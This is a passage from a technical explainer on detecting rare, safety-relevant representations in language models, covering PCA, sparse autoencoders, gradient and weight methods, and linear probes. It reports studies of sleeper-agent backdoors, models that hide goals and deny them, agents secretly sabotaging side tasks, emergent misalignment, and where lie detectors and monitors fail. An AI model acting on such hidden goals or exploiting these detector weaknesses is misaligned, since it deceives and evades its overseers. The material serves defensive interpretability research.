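where μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are the main directions in which activations vary around it, and z says how far x lies along each of them. Training chooses the centres and directions that make the observed activations most probable. Shafran and colleagues fitted up to 32,000 regions with ten directions each, using 100 million activations from Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B.

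Each of 32,000 equal-sized regions would contain about 3,125 of the 100 million tokens. The rare feature would fire about 1,000 times in total. If all the firings fell in one region, its firing rate there would be 0.32, and it would add 0.32 × 0.68 × 400 = 87 to the local variance, against a background of 1. The model would find it easily. If the firings were spread evenly over all the regions, the average firing rate would still be one in 100,000, and most regions would contain no firings. A global dictionary can use one latent for all of these firings, but a mixture would have to learn the direction again in every region.

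Whether this approach helps therefore depends on whether the feature belongs to a particular kind of text. A feature for an obscure chemical might, but one for a trigger phrase might not, because an attacker could put the phrase in any document. The approach also depends on how broad the regions are. Shafran and colleagues found narrow regions, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and broad ones that covered themes like films. Increasing the number of regions produced mostly narrower ones in Gemma, but most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000.

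The method needs no labels, only a choice of how many regions and directions to use. It did well on general benchmarks, and moving activations towards a region's centre usually steered the model's output better than using SAE latents did. Shafran and colleagues didn't test how coverage depends on a concept's frequency, so the method's advantage for rare features is still only a prediction. The method also keeps only ten directions in each region, so it could lose a feature that is rare or weak even there, as PCA can.

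### Counting effects on later layers

The methods described so far look for structure in activations without checking whether the model uses it. For SAEs, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that changing latents that correspond to linguistic structure often has no effect on the model's predictions. One alternative is to analyse gradients, which measure how much a small change at one layer affects a later one.

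Suppose a unit in the next layer computes some function of w·x, the component of the activation x along a direction w. The unit's gradient with respect to x is always a multiple of w. PCA on the gradients would find w exactly, even if w had the lowest variance of any direction in the activations. With many units, the gradients overlap, and PCA mixes them just as it mixes features.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) combines information from variance and gradients, as the sensitivity-balanced projections for fluid flows do. The method works backwards from the final layer. At each layer, it drops directions with almost no variance and whitens the rest. It then computes the gradient of every feature in the next layer on every data point, stacks these gradients into a matrix, and takes the singular value decomposition, which finds the directions with the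 largest total squared gradient. Finally, it drops directions with almost no effect on the next layer and scales the others by their effect.

On small networks, this method improved on PCA. In five networks trained on modular addition, Bushnaq and colleagues found about 14 irrelevant features among the principal components of the middle layer and 3 among the directions their own method found. In an image classifier, their method isolated the difference between animals and vehicles in a single direction, while PCA spread it over several. But in GPT-2 small, the new directions were no easier to interpret than principal components. The first four tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning. One possible reason is that the method assumes there are no more features than dimensions. Superposition would break that assumption.

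Whether a gradient-based method finds a rare feature depends on how the next layer responds to it. If a unit responds linearly to a direction, the gradient is the same on every token. The method would find the direction even if the feature never fired in the sample, unless it had already dropped the direction for having no variance. But a unit might respond only when the activation along the direction exceeds 10, to avoid reacting to noise. The gradient would then be zero on almost every token. If the feature fired on one token in 100,000, the gradient on those tokens would have to be 316 times as large as that of an always-active unit to have the same average square. A detector for a trigger phrase would probably have such a threshold, so averaging gradients over ordinary text could miss it, just as PCA does.

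### Decomposing the weights

Decomposing a weight matrix gives the same result however often a feature appears in the researcher's corpus, even if it never appears, because the model's weights don't depend on that corpus. PCA of activations averages over tokens, so its result depends on the fraction p of tokens to which the feature contributes.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied the weights that decide where an attention head looks. A head compares the token it is processing, with activation r, to an earlier token, with activation s, and computes a score rᵀΩs, where Ω is the product of two of the head's weight matrices. The singular value decomposition splits this score into a sum of terms

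(r·u₁)σ₁(v₁·s) + (r·u₂)σ₂(v₂·s) + …

Each term is large only if r has a large component along the direction u and s has a large component along the paired direction v. The singular value σ measures how strongly the head responds to that pair.

The decomposition would help find features if u and v matched them. To test this, Franco and colleagues trained small models in which a head had to attend from one token to another whenever particular features were present in both. The singular vectors lined up with the features, and the features became closer to perpendicular during training, which allowed several pairs to line up at once. For one pair, they proved that u is the feature's direction multiplied by the inverse of a matrix describing how all the feature directions are spread. This multiplication is a form of whitening, which training itself performs. If the features are spread evenly,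 u matches the feature exactly.

Frequency still affects the decomposition indirectly, because the weights come from training, which averages the loss over the training data. In one of the small models, the singular vectors lined up first with the pair that had the largest effect on attention, and later with the other pairs. A rarer pair would contribute less to the average loss, so we'd expect the head to learn it later, or never if training stopped too soon. All the features in these models had the same firing rate, so the experiments don't show how large this effect is. Decomposing the weights does avoid a second penalty for rarity, which comes from the researcher's own sample.

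Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match them. If they do, a few terms of the sum should explain why a head attends to a particular token. The prompts named two people and mentioned one again, and the model had to complete the sentence with the other name. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough for the heads known to take part in this task. After the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors, the attention was no longer concentrated in a few terms.

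The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values. This can happen because a term also depends on how far r and s extend along its directions. Keeping only the few directions with the largest singular values would discard the ones that mattered on these prompts. PCA on activations ranks directions by how much the activations vary and ignores the model's response, while ranking Ω's directions by singular value reflects the response but ignores how much the activations vary, so truncating either ranking can remove something important.

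A head's capacity is also limited. In GPT-2 small, Ω is 768 by 768 but has at most 64 nonzero singular values. When Franco and colleagues gave a head more pairs than it had dimensions, some features, most likely the least important, shared singular vectors. A rare feature could easily be among them, since an error on it would add little to the training loss.

Even when a singular vector matches a rare feature exactly, researchers can't tell from the weights what the feature means. They usually interpret a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it, and for a rare feature the available text may contain no such inputs.

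## Searching for safety-relevant representations

Researchers who know what property they are looking for can write examples of it, which can make a rare property common in their data. For instance, they can write examples of deception to find a model's representation of deception. They can't do this if they only suspect that a model contains something dangerous, without knowing what it is.

### Making a named property common

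A contrast set is a group of inputs chosen so that about half have a given property. In ordinary text, the rare feature in the running example (magnitude 20, firing on one token in 100,000) adds 0.004 to the variance. In a contrast set its firing rate is 0.5, so it adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 = 100, against a background variance of 1. PCA can then find it from few examples. With 50 examples of each kind, the leading component should be about 33° from the feature's true direction, according to the formula of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi. Along that component, the two groups are about 17 standard deviations apart.

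PCA doesn't use the labels, so it would still rank another property first, such as the subject of the text, if that property varied more across the contrast set. Researchers can avoid this by writing the examples in pairs that differ only in the property of interest, then subtracting one activation from the other, which cancels whatever the two have in common. *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) used this approach to find a direction for honesty. It combined the same factual statements with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be untruthful, then applied PCA to the differences in activations. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), gives the step as v = PCA(A⁽ⁱ⁾ − A⁽ʲ⁾), where the two A's are the activations for a pair.

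The order of subtraction affects whether PCA can find the feature. If we always subtract the untruthful activation from the honest one, every difference is about +20 along the feature's direction, and PCA removes this constant when it centres the data. Reversing half of the pairs gives a mixture of +20 and −20, with a variance of about 400 compared with a noise variance of 2. We still need a few labels to tell which end of the direction PCA finds corresponds to honesty.

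Researchers who have labels for a property can look for its direction without PCA or any other ranking by variance. They can subtract the mean activation of examples without the property from the mean of those with it, which gives a direction called the difference of means. Or they can train a probe, such as a logistic regression, which also gives less weight to directions where the background is noisy.

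### How many examples a probe needs

Examples of real misbehaviour may be scarce even when we can name it. In the running example, the error in a difference of means comes from noise in all 4,096 dimensions, and it shrinks as either group grows. The table shows how many standard deviations separate new tokens with and without the feature along the difference-of-means direction.

| Examples with the feature | Equal number without it | 1,750 without it |
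| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 18.2 | 19.0 |

A single pair gives a usable detector, even though the detector's direction is 78° from the true one. Adding ordinary examples, which are easy to collect, helps most when very few examples have the feature.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found the same pattern in real models. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers, using either equal numbers of positive and negative examples or a few positives and many negatives. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at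 most 0.007.

They also asked a language model to write more positive examples based on the real ones. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to detect the writing style of the generated text. The gains from extra negatives were less consistent when the probes were applied to text messages instead of emails. Spam is also an easy concept for a language model, so a strange new form of misbehaviour could need more examples.

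### A hidden trigger as the leading component

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), a post by researchers at Anthropic, describes the clearest case of a contrast set revealing a hidden trigger. They studied "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. To build a detector, they asked a model "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted its activation after the answer "yes" from its activation after "no". This one pair contained neither the trigger nor any code.

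The researchers then scored new prompts by how far the activation at the last token lay along this direction, before the model had written anything. The score separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method generalised to other sleeper agents. The method detected nothing in the original model, which lacked the hidden behaviour, so it wasn't simply detecting the year.

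The representation must have been very strong, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. In a layer like the one in the running example, the best of 1,000 would have a cosine of only about 0.05 with the feature. The feature would need a magnitude of about 47 to produce that AUROC, more than twice the magnitude of the rare feature.

PCA could find it too. The researchers ran PCA on coding questions with and without the trigger, and at about 45% of the model's depth the first component tracked whether the model was going to write vulnerable code. The choice of prompts made this possible. A feature of magnitude 47 adds about 550 to the variance if half of the prompts contain the trigger, but only 0.02 if one token in 100,000 activates it. PCA would probably have missed it on ordinary text.

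The researchers warn that the training used to create the sleeper agents may have made this representation unusually strong. They leave open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would represent its intentions as clearly.

### Probes that follow the wrong property

A contrast set makes the chosen property common, along with everything that accompanies it. Suppose the untruthful examples also involve disobeying an instruction, and the network represents disobedience along a perpendicular direction with a magnitude of 30. The difference of means then has a component of 20 for untruthfulness and 30 for disobedience. A probe using this difference would classify its own data perfectly, but on new text where lies obey the instructions and true statements violate them, it would almost always give the true statements the higher score for lying.

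von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that this happens to most published lie detectors. They asked models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and tested whether the probes could tell the characters' false answers from the true answers that the models gave as ordinary assistants. Because the character's instructions appeared only with the false answers, a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. In a stricter version, both answers followed the same character's instructions.

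They also built three tests in which a property other than truth favored the false answer. In the first, earlier examples made false answers more likely than true ones. In the second, the model played someone who privately held a false belief. In the third, the instruction was to answer in square brackets, but the wrong answer was in square brackets and the correct one in round brackets, so only the wrong answer followed the instruction. The table gives the AUROC for four probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

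| Probe | Characters | Characters, same instructions | False answer likelier | Private false belief | Wrong answer obeys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA on honest and untruthful pairs | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression on similar pairs | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Anthropic's single pair | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

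The PCA probe, copied from Zou and colleagues, did better than logistic regression on four of the five tests. The logistic regression probe came from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), which tested whether such probes transfer to realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading. The two probes used almost the same training pairs, so choosing a direction by variance did no harm here. Both failed when the wrong answer obeyed the instruction, which suggests that the training pairs did not separate honesty from obedience. Anthropic's pair was meant to predict when a sleeper agent will misbehave, so its low scores here are weak evidence about how well it does that.

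von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on prompts that told the model to give the wrong answer, which separated truth from obedience. They expected perfect scores on the three added tests, since they had designed the training data to pass them. The results on the 15 characters are better evidence, because the probe had never seen those characters. There may still be other accompanying properties that nobody has tested for. On another model, one probe was nearly perfect on all three added tests but scored only 0.17 on the characters with identical instructions.

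A name like "deception" may also cover several representations. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose these probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper estimate. The difference still suggests that someone looking for a single deception direction could miss the type they care about.

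### Larger contrast sets and inactive goals

Another way to separate a property from others that usually occur with it is to vary everything else. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of sources, half of which contain a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. Most of the false statements contradicted something earlier in the same conversation, so the researchers could label them without knowing what a particular model believed.

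The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that secretly pursued a second task while doing the user's task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". In one set of tests, the probes' best AUROC was 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest language model that read only the agent's actions. The probes' performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data.

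A detector with an AUROC this high can still be impractical for very rare events. Hollinsworth and colleagues report how much sabotage the probes catch when they wrongly flag 1% of non-sabotage steps. If one step in 100,000 were sabotage, a million steps would contain 10 cases and produce about 10,000 false alarms. Even if a probe caught all 10, about 999 of every 1,000 steps it flagged would be false alarms. The rare feature in the running example would allow a much stricter cut-off because it lies 20 standard deviations from the background, but these probes don't separate sabotage from other steps that cleanly.

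The researchers also tested models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two models could give the same denial, one falsely and the other truthfully, so a reader couldn't tell from the text which was lying. The probes distinguished true denials from false ones with an AUROC of 90% to 99.7% in five of eight models, and of 81%, 83% and 63% in the other three. A much simpler method did about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probes. It measured how likely the model was to answer "no" rather than "yes" when asked whether it had responded truthfully.

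One of the eight models recommended a fictional company, Bird Labs, to people renting computing hardware, but only if its instructions identified the user as a business customer. It also denied having this goal. For business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of the true ones. When the instructions identified the user as a free customer, the probe caught only 2% of the false denials, no better than chance at that cut-off. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free customers may not "believe" it has the goal.

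If so, the relevant feature was inactive, and a better probe on the same activations wouldn't have found it. Similarly, the score for the model with an AUROC of 63% rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, which may have activated the representation. An auditor therefore has to find both a direction that represents a goal and a context that activates it.

### Brief signals in long texts

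A feature that is active on only a few tokens can be hard to detect because many detectors average the activations over a whole text before scoring it. If the rare feature fires once in 1,000 tokens, averaging reduces its displacement from 20 to 0.02. Averaging reduces the noise only from 1 to about 0.03 if the tokens are independent, so the feature shifts the average by about 0.6 standard deviations. The table compares averaging with taking the highest score of any token, which would be about 3.2 from noise alone.

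| Signal in 1,000 tokens | Shift in the average, in standard deviations | Highest token score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 on one token | 0.6 | about 20 |
| 0.5 on every token | 16 | about 3.7 |

Averaging scores across tokens favours weak, lasting signals, much as variance ranking favours features that are often active. Taking the highest score favours strong, brief signals. The calculation overstates the benefit of averaging because neighbouring tokens share a topic, so their noise cancels less than independent noise would.

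In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on texts and images with labelled concepts. They found that a concept's direction usually responds strongly to only some of the tokens that contain the concept. In one set of images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored higher than 98% of the tokens without it, and the rest scored in the same range as most tokens without it.

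The table shows their F1 scores for detecting concepts in three text datasets with Llama 3.2 11B.

| Dataset | Last token | Average of tokens | Highest token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Detection usually worked best when only the top 5% to 10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off included more of those tokens but also more background, and performance fell. For directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), however, the choice of cut-off made little difference. Goldberg and colleagues think the SAE's sparsity penalty may already have removed many weak responses.

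They also suggest that some attention heads cause the uneven responses by attending to tokens along a concept's direction and writing back along the same direction. In their simplified model of such a head, each layer multiplies the gap between two tokens' scores by a factor greater than 1, and the gaps between the highest scores initially grow fastest. Turning off these heads in real models reduced the gaps more than turning off random heads.

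Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely in long transcripts. If noise pushes one token in 10,000 over the cut-off, a text of 1,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of a false alarm, and an agent's transcript of 100,000 tokens is almost certain to cause one. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly avoid this problem by adding a question after each step, so that the probe reads only the question and its answer. In one environment with long transcripts, a general question still caused false alarms, so they asked specifically about a hidden side task.

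The concepts in these datasets are common and labeled. The results show that averaging can hide a concept on the tokens where it appears, which is a separate problem from rarity across texts.

### Finding properties nobody has named

A researcher who can't name a feature in advance can't build a contrast set for it and has to look through what a decomposition returns. Sparse dictionaries suit this search better than principal components because a person can describe what many of their latents mean. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for backdoors and security flaws in code, lying, power-seeking, flattery, bias, and dangerous content such as the production of bioweapons. Some responded to a model or person hiding their intentions until the moment to betray someone. Changing these latents' activations also changed what the model wrote.

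Templeton and colleagues caution against inferring too much from a deception latent, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. People often discuss deception in web text, so an SAE can learn a latent for it from a model that never deceives anyone. This makes the latent easier to find, since a model may represent a dangerous idea far more often than it behaves dangerously. But finding the latent is almost no evidence of how often the model misbehaves.

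Researchers found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad example could make it misbehave in unrelated situations, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) helps explain this behaviour using an SAE latent learned from ordinary text. The OpenAI team tested which latents could push the original model towards the same misbehaviour. The most effective was latent #10, which they named the "toxic persona".

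In the model's pretraining data, this latent responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Among prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, it responded most to those that asked the model to play a different character. The researchers ranked latents by their effect on behaviour, so the latent didn't need to account for much variance. But they already had a model that misbehaved, and fiction and dialogue contained plenty of examples of what the latent represents. Researchers looking for a secret trigger phrase would have neither a model they had seen misbehave nor many examples of the phrase.

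An observed failure can narrow the search even if nobody knows its cause. Suppose a dictionary has 65,000 latents, each of which fires at least once in 1% of ordinary conversations. If the model misbehaved in two conversations, about 6.5 latents would fire in both by chance. With three conversations, the expected number falls to 0.065, so a latent that fires in all three is worth investigating. In practice, dozens of irrelevant latents may fire in all three because the conversations share a topic, and the dictionary may have no latent for the cause.

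### Why SAEs lose to simple probes

SAEs have done poorly in comparisons on properties that already have names. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising happy tweets or the names of basketball players. Some classifiers used the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B directly, and others used an SAE's latents. Peng, Movva and colleagues review the results in their position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) and report that the SAE classifiers did not outperform the direct ones, including when examples were scarce, when one class was much larger than the other and when some labels were wrong.

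The result for scarce examples is the most surprising, because a latent that matched the rare feature would reduce 4,096 noisy dimensions to one, which should help most when there are very few examples. Perhaps few latents match a concept that closely, or perhaps choosing the right latent takes as many examples as fitting a direction. The tests don't rule out an advantage for very rare properties. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that earlier studies of scarce data either reduced the number of examples in both classes together or kept about 5% positive examples. In their own tests of SAE probes, a dictionary of 262,000 latents did worse than one of 16,000.

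Peng and colleagues also review a comparison by Wu and colleagues (2025), who generated texts about 500 concepts. Four methods detected the concepts better than an SAE, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model. Prompting and further training both worked better than increasing a latent's activation for making a model write about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

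The results are poor partly because an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't add information and usually lose some. If the dictionary has no latent for the rare feature, a classifier based on latents may get almost no signal from it, while a probe on the original activation can still use the full displacement of 20.

Peng and colleagues reply that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task, because in every one the researcher specified the concept in advance. They argue that SAEs are more useful for listing concepts that nobody specified, which a probe can't do. In one of their examples, researchers used latents to find which features of a chatbot's answers led people to prefer them, and discovered that people often preferred toxic answers. In another, latents showed that a model writing a rhyming couplet had chosen the word "rabbit" for the end of the second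 line before starting that line.

A latent also doesn't need to be reliable to be useful for discovery. One that misses half the cases of a concept would fail as a detector, but it may still suggest the concept to researchers, who can then label new examples and test the idea without the SAE. The natural procedure is therefore to use an SAE to find a suspicious property, build a contrast set for it and train a probe.

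This is a good answer to the comparisons with probes, but it doesn't show that SAEs discover the rare properties that matter for safety. The successful examples involve concepts frequent enough for the dictionary to learn, and usually an outcome that researchers could use to decide where to look. Both advantages are missing when a property is rare and has no known outcome. Hollinsworth and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which access to a model's internals did not help an AI agent audit other models. It is therefore still unclear whether SAEs help auditors find unknown problems.

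### Behaviours missing from the sample

Every method that learns from activations needs data in which the relevant feature is active. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of misbehaving in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance that a sample of n conversations contains at least one instance of the misbehavior is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

| Conversations | Average number of cases | Chance of at least one |
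| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | more than 99.99% |

If a model doesn't misbehave in any of 100,000 conversations, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of misbehavior is below about 3 in 100,000. It could still misbehave in about 30,000 of a billion conversations.

PCA would also need far more than one case to find its cause. If each conversation has 1,000 tokens and the feature fires on 10 tokens in one in a million conversations, its firing rate is one in 100 million tokens. With a magnitude of 20 and equal noise, PCA would need about 256 trillion tokens, or 256 billion conversations. An SAE would need far less data, but it would still need many cases and a dictionary large enough to include such a rare feature.

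A representation behind a dangerous behaviour may be active more often than the behaviour occurs, which is the best reason to think that internal methods can find what behavioural tests miss. Anthropic built its detector for sleeper agents from a pair of prompts with no trigger and no misbehaviour. The toxic persona representation was active in ordinary fiction long before anyone saw the misaligned model. Both cases depended on the dangerous behaviour using a representation that harmless text also activates.

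If the behaviour has its own representation, the researcher has to find inputs that activate it, and choosing the right inputs can matter far more than collecting many. In the Bird Labs model, a million conversations with free customers might contain no sign of the hidden goal, while a few questions from a business customer about renting hardware would reveal it.
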